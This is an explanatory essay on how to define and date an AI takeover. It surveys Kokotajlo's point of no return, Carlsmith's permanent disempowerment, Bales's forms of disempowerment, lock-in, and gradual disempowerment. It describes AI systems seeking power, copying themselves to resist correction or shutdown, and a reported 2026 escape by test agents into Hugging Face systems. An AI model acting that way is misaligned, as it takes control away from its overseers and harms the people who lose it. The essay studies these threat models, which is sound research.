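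Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with the substance. He accepted that the post might have made the date seem like an objective fact, but pointed out that he had defined it relative to a "we", which could be a group or a single person with some influence over the future. This is fair, since the "we" is in the post's opening sentence. But he didn't specify what means the group has, and in the critic's example the date depends on those means. A new safety technique or legal power would give the same people more time, as a stronger net would.

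Another commenter on *The date of AI Takeover* compared the idea to the film *Armageddon*, in which whether the heroes blow up an asteroid early enough is a separate question from when it would hit the Earth. The same commenter pointed out that the idea fails if "could" has no limits, because in principle somebody could always type in the code of a safe superintelligence, so it would never be too late. A usable definition has to count only plans that the group could both find and carry out.

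### Influence that drains away

The critic also doubted that there is a single day when it becomes too late to act, because influence over the future is so complicated that it would be surprising if it ran out at an identifiable moment. The critic argued that people who are pessimistic about AI should think most of the loss has already happened. On this view, the world lost some of its chances when OpenAI launched, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not set aside his other work in 1960 to work on the problem, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

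Kokotajlo had allowed for this in the post, writing that the loss of control might take several years and might already have begun, but the critic thought he had treated the underlying reality as an afterthought. Kokotajlo answered that he measured the loss against the influence people hold now. Even if they had far more five years ago, the point of no return comes when most of the little they have left is gone, so it is in the future by definition.

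Influence can also grow, and a definition that assumes steady decline would miss such recoveries. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their controlled environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By September, according to Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*, members of Congress had proposed laws on emergency shutdown and a ban on superintelligence, and one of them cited the incident as evidence of how quickly a hypothetical risk can become real. Safety researchers probably found it easier to get people to listen after the break-in.

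### A formal version

The exchange suggests a more exact definition. The one below is a construction for comparison, and neither Kokotajlo nor his critic proposed it.

Take a group G. At time t, let p(t) be the probability of catastrophe if G carries on as it otherwise would. Let q(t) be the lowest probability that G could achieve with any plan it could find and carry out from that time on. The difference between them is G's leverage, the most by which it can still reduce the risk:

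L(t) = p(t) − q(t)

The definition also needs a threshold e, the smallest reduction that counts as significant. The point of no return for G and e is the earliest time T such that L(t) ≤ e for every t from T onwards. Requiring the inequality to keep holding after T excludes temporary losses of influence.

The following invented numbers compare a group of safety researchers with a coalition of governments. Leverage is assumed to stay at or below its final value after year 6.

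| Year | Probability of catastrophe if nothing changes | Researchers' leverage | Governments' leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 6 points | 15 points |
| 2 | 32% | 4 points | 14 points |
| 3 | 35% | 1.5 points | 12 points |
| 4 | 38% | 0.5 points | 6 points |
| 5 | 40% | 0.2 points | 3 points |
| 6 | 40% | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |

If e is 5 percentage points, the researchers reach their point of no return in year 2 and the governments reach theirs in year 5. If e is 1 point, the dates are year 4 and year 6. The AI systems are the same in all four cases, so the dates differ only because of the choice of group and threshold.

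A catastrophe may still be avoided after the point has passed. In year 6, the probability that one ever happens is 40 per cent. The systems might turn out to be harmless, or somebody outside both groups might intervene, but neither group can do much to change the odds.

The definition is flawed because leverage also falls to zero when the danger is over. If somebody found a reliable way to align AI and the probability of catastrophe dropped to 0.1 per cent, no plan could lower it by a full percentage point, so the moment of success would qualify as a point of no return. Requiring that p(t) also remain high would exclude this case.

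Kokotajlo's reply about present influence in effect makes the threshold e a fraction of the leverage the group has when it asks. Suppose the fraction is one-fifth. Researchers who ask in year 1 have 6 points of leverage, so their threshold is 1.2 points and the point of no return falls in year 4. If they ask again in year 3, they have 1.5 points left, so the threshold drops to 0.3 points and the point of no return moves to year 5. A group that kept updating its baseline could lose influence for years and still believe that the point of no return lay ahead. Updating is reasonable for someone deciding what to do next, who can use only the influence that remains, but dating a takeover requires a fixed baseline.

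### Deadline claims of 2026

In 2026, several prominent people estimated how much time was left to deal with AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, privately briefed members of the US Congress in September. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), citing NBC News. Mint reported the remark as being about how long humans have.

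These are different claims, and the second is much bleaker. Humanity includes Congress, so it has every option Congress has and many more, such as a decision by the AI companies to stop. For a given threshold, humanity therefore cannot run out of time before Congress does. The term "lawmakers" is also imprecise, because the House had adjourned ahead of the November elections and voters had not yet chosen the members who would serve for much of Hinton's year.

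The time left to act also depends on which law they might pass. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring developers to keep the technical ability to slow, pause or shut down dangerous systems. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had arranged for Hinton to address senators of both parties on 16 September (The Next Web, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*), proposed a ban on creating superintelligence and a temporary halt to advanced development. The ban has to take effect before anyone creates superintelligence, whereas a shutdown rule is useful until the systems can get round it. Hinton told CNN that a "kill switch" would not hold up in the long run.

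Whether it is still possible to act also depends on how power is distributed inside Congress. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reports that a senator tried to fast-track a shutdown bill that week, but one fellow Republican objected and blocked the attempt. The Senate had the power to pass the bill even though its sponsor could not do so alone.

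In November, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a significant risk within six to twelve months, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează*, a Romanian report based on the *Telegraph*. Hinton said that he had been telling people AI might become smarter than humans within ten years, and that it was terrifying to hear Christiano speak of 18 months. Christiano's three years refer to a takeover, the 18 months seem to refer to AI surpassing human intelligence, and the year that Hinton gave Congress was the time left to act. If Kokotajlo is right, the time left to prevent the takeover Christiano warned of is shorter than three years by an unknown amount.

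Hinton took the warning to European heads of government at a summit in Dublin on 13 November (Euronews, *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit*, 2026). NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026) reports that the leaders will return to the subject on 5 February 2027, twelve weeks later. That delay is almost half of a six-month period but only a small part of a three-year one. The "we" at the summit also differed from Christiano's. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and can press for changes at OpenAI directly, while European governments would have to work through law, money or diplomacy.

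Some deadlines for action depend on an event rather than a date. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) discusses the possibility that AI systems take over AI research and compress years of progress into months or less. It urges policymakers to get a better view of this automation and develop ways to constrain it. Olson (2026) reported the warning for Axios in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. Such a deadline doesn't require guessing a year, but people have to agree on whether the event has begun. Hinton told reporters in September that AI was already designing better AI, in which case the window may already be closing. The paper forecasts that AI systems will automate most AI research within a few years, which would leave most of the change still to come.

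In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) worries that people will repeat a warning about AI as if it set a date for extinction. The warning came from the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who said that people developing AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. Davila Montenegro argues that a forecast needs a clearly defined event. Someone who predicts dangerous capabilities by 2030 would need separate arguments that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat the safeguards, and that they will then eliminate humanity. This criticism applies even more to claims about the time left to act, because nobody could observe a point of no return passing, whereas everyone could see in 2031 that a prediction of extinction by 2030 had failed.

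Some campaigners think the exact date hardly matters. *Enough about AI timelines*, which defends the campaign group PauseAI, argues that a strong intervention is worth pursuing whether the danger is near or far, and that one which depends on every small change in the forecasts is probably too fragile to work on. This helps with choosing a policy, but a campaigner still needs at least a rough date to know which government to persuade to adopt it.

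If the date is uncertain, people also have to choose which year to treat as the deadline. A January 2026 discussion that links to *The date of AI Takeover* is about a post whose title proposes using the year by which the chance reaches 10 per cent, not 50. The earlier deadline suits a loss that nobody can reverse, because someone who is ready only by the 50 per cent year has an even chance of being too late.

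### Turning points in hindsight

Historians call a similar idea a "turning point" and usually identify one long afterwards, whereas journalists use such terms as events unfold. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) described growing alarm inside the AI industry in September 2026, when nobody could know whether that month would prove to be a tipping point. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent.

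Even in hindsight, the date when it became too late to act can depend heavily on which group is considered. In the conquest of Peru, Atahualpa had lost most of his options by the end of 1532, but Manco Inca still had a real chance of driving the Spaniards out of Cuzco four years later.

Even in hindsight, however, it can be hard to tell when it became too late to act. Historians know that Manco's siege failed but not whether a different plan would have succeeded, so any claim about when it became too late for him depends on what untried plans would have achieved. Kokotajlo's critic imagined an AI writing the history of its own victory. The AI could record exactly when it took over, but to say when people had lost the ability to stop it, it would have to work out what they might have done in an enormous number of other circumstances. The critic did not expect the answer to be a date.

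## The permanent loss of human power

Dating the point of no return depends on what people might have done, which nobody can observe. The loss of power is an actual event, so it should be easier to date. Much of the later literature describes this loss in the wording that Carlsmith proposed in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He argues that by 2070 people may be able to build AI systems that plan and understand how power works, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that some of these systems will seek power in unintended ways because of faults in their objectives. His fifth premise is that some of this power-seeking will scale "to the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity".

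### The words of the definition

Carlsmith defines power as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, such as money, computing power, factories and political influence. He describes people as disempowered relative to the AI systems, so in principle people could be richer and healthier than they are today and still count as disempowered, if AI systems held nearly all the power.

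The mark before "all" means "nearly", and Carlsmith puts no number on it. The takeover would still be complete if a few people kept some influence, perhaps because they were useful to an AI system. His estimate also excludes cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people. If a dictator used obedient AI systems to rule everyone else, nearly all of humanity would lose power, but no AI system would have taken it.

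In the full premise, the power-seeking scales "in aggregate", so no single system has to disempower humanity alone, but the combined effect must be enormous. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that power-seeking AI systems cause more than $1 trillion of damage, which he equates with about six Hurricane Katrinas. He stresses that this is far from the disempowerment of humanity. By an estimate he cites, Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, and people still ran the country afterwards.

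Carlsmith asks whether humans "have been left out", rather than who rules the world. He gives the example of chimpanzees, which have little power compared with humans even though no single person or institution runs the world. Similarly, AI systems could compete and form alliances without any one of them winning, and humans could still lose power. Carlsmith thinks the human position would be tenuous if practically all of the most capable systems were seeking power in unintended ways and also controlled most scientific, technological and economic growth.

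This test can give a completion date for a multipolar world, where Bostrom's singleton never appears. The comparison with chimpanzees does not help to find that date, because chimpanzees never ran the world and nobody can name the year in which humans left them out. Humans run the world through governments, companies and armies, so an observer could at least check which of these still followed human decisions.

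Carlsmith is more cautious when other writers use chimpanzees to argue that greater intelligence brings control. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. Humans also arose through an evolutionary process that chimpanzees did nothing to steer, whereas people can control much of how they build AI. These are good reasons to doubt that AI will disempower people, but they do not affect the narrower point that a group can be powerless without having a single ruler.

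The loss must also be unintentional. Carlsmith does not assume that humans have a right to rule forever, and he thinks that sharing power with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may be right. He objects to systems that force this on people. If humans do share power, he wants them to do so "on purpose, with full knowledge of what we were doing and why".

Few real decisions would meet that standard. In another of Carlsmith's examples, chimpanzees can design vaccines, win elections and make fortunes for the people who use them. Some people would use them despite the risks, and those who refused would lose their elections or fall behind their competitors. Everyone would be acting deliberately, but nobody would have decided that chimpanzees should run the world. Such a loss of power would presumably still be unintentional in Carlsmith's sense.

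### Sharing power with systems nobody can correct

Carlsmith also describes a middle case, in which people share power with AI systems that gained it in ways nobody intended. People might be unable to remove such a system, or unwilling to accept the damage that removing it would cause. The system might have made so many copies of itself that destroying them all would require shutting down the internet or wrecking every existing computer. Or it might control weapons so powerful that continued fighting would be ruinous. The two sides might then reach a compromise, or people might confine the system to one domain.

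People in this position are not yet disempowered by Carlsmith's definition, because they still hold some power. But he calls the situation "quite dire" and doubts that it would be stable. A system with long-term goals that had already taken power and resisted correction would still have reasons to seek more, and opportunities to do so as long as it remained present. The Incas of Vilcabamba had a comparable arrangement with Spain from 1566, which Spain ended six years later.

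If such an arrangement collapsed after thirty years, historians could date the takeover to the collapse or to the day people gave up trying to correct the system. Carlsmith's definition fits the collapse better, because people would lose their remaining power then. Kokotajlo's point of no return might fall on the earlier day, if nothing people did in those thirty years could have saved them.

### Three ways to lose power

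Carlsmith's phrase does not specify what kind of power people lose. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales separates three forms of disempowerment in a paper on takeovers in which AI systems actively seize power (Bales (2024), *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*):

| Form | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI systems have illegitimate power over people | AI systems use force to make people work for them |
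| Incapacitation | People cannot build a good life for themselves | AI systems take so many resources that people cannot get food or shelter |
| Disenfranchisement | Humanity has no influence over the shape of civilisation | People keep the Earth while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way |

Having power over someone means being able to get them to do things they would not otherwise do. It is not always harmful. A basketball coach who decides how the team trains, with the players' consent and for their benefit, has power over them without disempowering them. Power over people becomes domination when it is illegitimate, for instance because its holder can ignore their interests. Bales discusses a view on which the ability to control people in this way counts as domination even if nobody uses it, but he focuses on active control.

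The three forms can arrive at different times. Suppose that by 2040 AI systems run the armies, banks and power grids and could force people to obey, but do not. In 2050 they start making every major decision about the future of civilisation without consulting humans. In 2070 their factories use so much land and energy that people can no longer feed themselves. If the ability to control people is enough for domination, it arrives in 2040, at about the same time as Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. Disenfranchisement follows in 2050 and incapacitation in 2070, so a writer who dates the takeover by "disempowerment" could mean any of the three years.

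The forms can also occur in a different order, or one can occur without the others. AI systems that took resources without giving anyone orders could incapacitate people without actively dominating them. In the Milky Way example, people would be disenfranchised but could still run a flourishing society on Earth. AI systems might permit this because they cared slightly about human welfare, or because people had weapons they could still use to retaliate after a first strike. Bales leaves it partly open whether this should count as disempowerment. By Carlsmith's relative standard it probably should, because AI systems would hold nearly all the power.

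None of the three follows automatically when AI systems gain power. Bales shows that one party's gain in power need not be another's loss, because the word has two meanings. A party that dominates another disempowers it, but a party can also gain the power to do things without anyone else losing power. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer becomes rich, and the patients also become able to do more. The usual arguments that AI systems will seek power are about the power to do things, so they do not yet show that people would lose any.

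Bales suggests that AI systems might take power from people to use their labour, prevent their interference or secure resources that both compete for. How much power people lose depends largely on the systems' goals. A system designed to advise on a single share trade within the next minute would gain little from controlling civilisation, but one designed to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, might treat even minor human interference as a threat. Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems have such unlimited goals and far exceed human abilities, but he considers the arguments for expecting such systems speculative.

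### Dung's argument for disempowerment by 2100

The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024) is more confident, arguing in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He gives extinction as an example of such an outcome. The pace of recent progress suggests to him that people could build an AI capable of this by then, and he argues that if they can, incentives and failures of coordination mean that somebody will. He expects some powerful systems to be misaligned, because making AI pursue its designers' goals appears to be a hard technical problem and many different actors might build such systems. He argues that misaligned systems will try to disempower humanity because doing so would help with a large range of misaligned goals. Dung concludes that if AI is capable of disempowering humanity and tries, it will succeed.

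This last inference holds only if "capable" is meant in a very strong sense. In the ordinary sense, Manco Inca was capable of retaking Cuzco in 1536, but he tried and failed. If "capable" means certain to succeed, the inference holds, but it is then harder to show that anyone could build such an AI by 2100.

The premises as Dung summarises them also do not explain why the loss of power would be permanent. Extinction would make it permanent, since nobody would be left to take power back, but if people survive, permanence needs a separate argument.

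### What permanence requires

Nobody can observe on the day of a takeover that humans have lost power permanently, so calling the loss permanent depends on a theory of why it would last.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong that theory has to be. If people have a 1 per cent chance of regaining power in each century, the chance that they are still powerless is 37 per cent after 10,000 years, but only about one in 23,000 after 100,000 years. For disempowerment to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, the chance of recovery could be no more than about one in 95,000 per century.

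The result changes if the chance of recovery falls over time. If it starts at 10 per cent per century and halves every century, people have about an 81 per cent chance of never regaining power, even though their chance of recovery in the first century is ten times as high as in the first example.

In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" to describe how a regime might become harder to remove, because short periods of entrenchment can turn into longer ones. He imagines a single world government whose leaders entrench their power. If they used each period in office to secure a longer one, they would not need to know at the start how to rule forever.

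Lock-in is a state of the world that is very unlikely to end once it begins. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make extreme forms of it technically feasible. They assume AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They list past sources of instability, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, rebellion, and new technologies or social changes that favoured different values. An institution run by AGI might avoid all of these.

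Such an institution could store an exact record of its goals in many places, with error correction to prevent copying mistakes. If experience might have changed its AI systems' values, it could start a fresh copy of the original system and consult it. It could also return systems to an earlier, well-tested state, or let many slightly different systems vote. With uncontested military and economic dominance, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival. Finnveden and colleagues think it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, unless it met a more powerful alien civilisation, ran out of usable resources or suffered a physical event that affected the whole universe.

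They claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely. Their main claim about millions of years also depends on a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up the institution and giving it the means to defend itself. MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, where he argues that several events with extremely lasting effects are fairly likely within our lifetimes, including the creation of institutions enforced by AGI. But in *Is there anything we can do*, a post about the paper, he writes that he is "not very confident" that such events will occur.

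It is also unclear how well the case for lock-in applies to a takeover by misaligned AI. The case assumes that somebody has learned how to give AI systems a chosen goal and keep it stable, but misaligned systems would exist because people had failed to do this. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if people never solve the problem but keep building more capable systems, misaligned AI systems will probably rule the world instead. But those systems might be unable to keep their own goals stable or pass them on to their successors.

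Human disempowerment could last even if AI systems' other goals changed, as long as they kept excluding people from power. Similarly, human empires have risen and fallen for thousands of years, but chimpanzees have never gained power as a result.

A better reason for doubt is that AI systems might no longer have a reason to control people. Bales suggests that a system might dominate people only while it needed their labour or their resistance was a threat. After that, it might leave them alone, particularly if its goals were modest. Carlsmith adds that serious failures could lead to product recalls, new laws or globally coordinated bans, as accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. But people can impose a ban only while they have the power to enforce it, so his example suggests that they could recover from a partial loss of power, not from a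 complete one.

Permanent disempowerment involves two events that may happen years apart. People lose power, and they lose the last chance of keeping it or getting it back. Either can come first. People might still rule when a permanent loss of power becomes unavoidable, or they might lose power while a revolt could still succeed. Permanent disempowerment is complete only once both events have happened.

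### From disempowerment to existential catastrophe

Carlsmith separates the claim that humanity will be permanently and unintentionally disempowered from the claim that this would be an existential catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar 2023) also lists them separately. Carlsmith is more confident in the second claim than in any of his other five premises, although he says that he has not thought about it very much. His credences in all six multiply to about 5 per cent.

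He loosely follows Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as any event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. In a footnote, he explains why a more exact definition is difficult. Ord says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to, and deliberately leaves open how to measure humanity's "potential".

One way to measure humanity's potential is by the best future still open to it. But an excellent future may be open to a totalitarian regime, or to an AI system, in the sense that the ruler could choose it. Carlsmith compares this to his own freedom to jump out of a window, which he does not intend to use. By this measure, a takeover might leave humanity's potential intact even though the AI system would almost certainly choose a terrible future.

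Another way would be to use the expected value of the future, which weights each outcome by its probability. Bad news alone could then count as an existential catastrophe. If astronomers discovered that the universe was much smaller than they had thought, the expected value of the future might fall drastically, although nothing in the world had changed. Carlsmith does not try to settle the matter.

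Whether the Milky Way example is an existential catastrophe depends on these choices. If the value of the future lies in what human beings can do with the galaxy's resources, almost all of that value is lost. If the AI systems are moral agents and build a good civilisation, Ord's broad sense of "humanity" may include them, and the loss could be small.

Carlsmith considers several reasons a future under AI rule might be good. One is that intelligent systems might all come to pursue the same goals because those goals are right. He doubts this, since a system programmed to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent. AI systems might also learn to cooperate because it serves their interests, but he thinks it unwise to rely on this when they are much more powerful than people. He finds it harder to rule out that they would be conscious and enjoy their lives, or share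 some human values.

Other objections come from philosophical views about future people, several of which appear in Thorstad (2026), *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Some philosophers hold that creating happy people who would otherwise never exist does not make the world better. Others argue that humanity's descendants might suffer, or that its posthuman successors might be wiser and more numerous. These objections do not affect when disempowerment occurs, since two historians could agree that people lost power in 2060 and still disagree about whether the loss was a catastrophe.

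### How much the argument has to show

Thorstad's own criticism concerns an earlier step, the claim that AI systems with many different goals would seek power. The usual name for this idea is instrumental convergence. Thorstad separates three versions of it:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would increase the chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
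- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad argues that the case for existential catastrophe needs the last of these, while its defenders often state only the first. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want some power, but very few want permanent control over all of humanity, and Thorstad thinks most would find the prospect unappealing even if they could have it.

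One common argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that nearly any system will be misaligned to some degree. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no threat to humanity. The argument needs systems whose goals are so badly wrong that they would accept human disempowerment to achieve them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined one that gives every living person tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

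This is weak evidence because it shows that the model can explain why the plan is wrong, but not how a system would act if it had the chance. Thorstad himself says that a system with the goal of disempowering humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans.

He is more persuasive on a mathematical argument for power-seeking that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it a reward. The power of a state s measures how well the agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

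Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total value of the best plan that starts in s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Turner and colleagues proved that a state has at least as much power as another, under most ways of rearranging the rewards, if it offers copies of all the other's options. An agent that shuts down can never leave that state, so under most rearrangements the best plan avoids shutdown.

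In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent values shutdown at 3 and seven other states at 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1 and 1, so it will choose to shut down. If someone shuffles the eight values at random, the 3 will usually land on another state, and most of the shuffled agents will avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that this is weak evidence of how a real agent would behave, because training does not shuffle values at random. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he does not think he could easily have had these values reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it does not make him much more likely to commit a crime.

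He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states from which the agent can never return. If agents prefer whatever offers more options, most of them will go to Dreamland, and the danger is easy to fix. But if a sophisticated agent would notice that these states are much the same, the number of options is a poor guide to what it will do. Even if the theorem shows that agents would resist shutdown, it does not show that they would disempower humanity to prevent it.

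Thorstad is right that seeking some power differs from seeking enough to disempower everyone. But Carlsmith's premise is about power-seeking in aggregate, and many systems with modest aims might together cause a loss that none of them aimed for. Bales compares this to a plague of locusts stripping an area of its vegetation. Anyone who relies on this possibility has to explain why people would not stop the process while the losses were still small.

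There is still little direct evidence on how much power AI systems would seek. In 2023, Hadshar found no public example of misaligned power-seeking, and thought it hard to be extremely confident that it did or did not pose an existential risk. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can gain unauthorized access, but not that they would seek power without limit.

### The end of the last independent state

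The closest historical counterpart to permanent disempowerment is the fall of a people's last independent state, with no later restoration. The two tests are similar, though Carlsmith and Bales do not compare them. Under the historical test, a conquest is not complete while part of the losing side still governs itself, so the conquest of the Incas ended with the fall of Vilcabamba.

Poland shows how a forecast of permanence can fail. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the last of its territory in 1795. An independent Poland returned in 1918, although an observer in 1850 would have had good reason to think the Polish state was gone forever. The Poles had survived as a people, and the empires that ruled them collapsed at the end of the First World War.

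Most conquered peoples survived, partly because their conquerors needed their labour, and some later regained self-rule. People might have neither advantage after an AI takeover. AI systems that did not need human labour would have less reason to keep people alive, and an institution that could copy itself and never aged might not collapse as empires do. In the Milky Way example, people would be better off than the Poles of 1850 in one respect, since they would still govern themselves on Earth, but the AI systems around them might never lose power.

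## Losing the collective ability to correct course

Some writers on AI describe a loss of power without a conqueror, in which people hand one task after another to AI systems for ordinary commercial and political reasons. On this view, the endpoint comes when society can no longer correct its own course.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gave an early version in two parts. In one, machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure, which often differs from what they want. A police force can reduce the number of reported crimes, for example, without making anyone safer. Life could therefore get worse for years while the official figures improved. In the other, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, which eventually causes sudden breakdowns. Christiano thought that failure would probably not come as a surprise attack by a malicious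 AI system.

In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people might be unable to go back. He compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees who do all the delegated work. By then, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the systems could stop anyone who tried to replace them. Using "people" loosely to include AI systems, he said that nearly everyone "doing anything in the world" would oppose the change.

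### Why institutions serve people

Christiano's systems resist being replaced, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if AI systems never coordinate to seek power and never improve suddenly. They begin with why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately steer these institutions when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Another, which Kulveit and colleagues think may matter more, is that the institutions need human work and thought to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

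In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of it for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn because firms need their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complex ones. If AI can do the complex tasks too, firms that keep people in charge will lose business to firms that do not. People will also have less reason to learn skills that they expect AI to replace, so human ability could decline before AI can do the work.

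Wages might give little warning. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and this has given them reasons to educate their citizens and extend political rights. States that live mainly on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to attack a crowd. If AI systems replaced them, a government would no longer have to worry about such refusals, and people could no longer turn to revolt as a last resort.

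Beliefs and customs have needed people to pass them on, so an ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and eventually read most cultural material, a harmful ideology could spread even without a healthy human population to sustain it.

### How the checks weaken one another

These institutions can correct one another, as when governments regulate markets, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes.

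Even a measure that restores people's influence in one area can weaken it in another. Suppose wages disappear and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can buy food again, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If the government also regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains more control over what they know about the government.

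This argument shows only that the checks could fail together. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Davidson (2025) replied that the three systems start in fairly good condition, so they might just as well keep one another that way. The best answer in *Gradual Disempowerment* is that the incentive to replace people with AI acts on all three at once. Companies want lower costs, governments want an advantage over rival states, and individuals want cheap help and patient company.

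### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have a smaller share of influence, much as in Bales's disenfranchisement. The economy could grow quickly while almost all of its activity served AI operations unrelated to human needs. Their cultural example is the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever, helped by modern tools, but remain marginal within modern states.

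In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets might stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive. Some goods, such as entertainment, could still be abundant.

The paper counts people as disempowered when they can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This could happen well before anyone goes hungry, and the paper treats it as an enormous loss of human potential even if people remain comfortable. It is less definite about when the loss of influence becomes irreversible. The abstract refers to an "effectively irreversible" loss, and the conclusion says the process could undermine society's usual means of correcting its course and leave people unable to recover. The loss therefore becomes final when those means fail,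 rather than at a particular level of income or with a particular event. But the paper leaves the location of the tipping points as a question for future research, so an observer could not use its account to date the loss.

### What the lost ability consists of

A more exact account comes from Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, who complain that researchers and governments often discuss losing control without saying what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise. Control in this sense has four parts:

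- Setting and resetting goals: people can decide what they want, and change their minds when a goal becomes impossible or harmful.
- A working control loop: they can sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, then check the result and start again.
- Requisite variety: they have enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs their plans, including enough speed, reach and range of responses. The term comes from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby.
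- Aligned parts: the people and organisations that carry out a plan have goals that support it, at least where their work overlaps.

The capacity to correct course counts only if people would use it. A heating system powerful enough for a blizzard can still leave the house cold if its owner has capped its output to save fuel.

Humanity can sometimes act as if it had a central authority, even though it has none and nobody designed its control loop. Chin and colleagues give the example of the ozone layer. Scientists detected that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover.

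On this account, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, AI-generated fake evidence could overwhelm the courts even if no AI system had power over judges. Whether control has been lost also depends on whose goals are considered and at what level. A delivery company can lose a truck and still deliver its parcels, and a driver who skids may recover and arrive safely.

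For the same reason, the account does not supply an endpoint by itself. Chin and colleagues say that losses of control of this kind have long existed, and many are temporary. Such a loss would mark a completed takeover only if it affected society's most important goals and left no way to restore what had failed.

### Reversing an automated tax system

Suppose a country hands its tax system to AI over fifteen years. AI systems assess returns, investigate fraud, hear most appeals and draft changes to the tax code, which has become too complicated for any person to read. The number of human inspectors falls from 50,000 to 2,000. Many citizens then suspect that the tax system favours AI companies and want people to run it again.

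They first have to agree on that goal. Voters who live on payments from the tax system may fear that any interruption will leave them without an income. AI systems might also have changed what voters want. Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed shifted people's political attitudes, and the shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. An experiment on one platform is limited evidence about a whole society, but it suggests that turning off an AI system may not undo its influence on people's goals.

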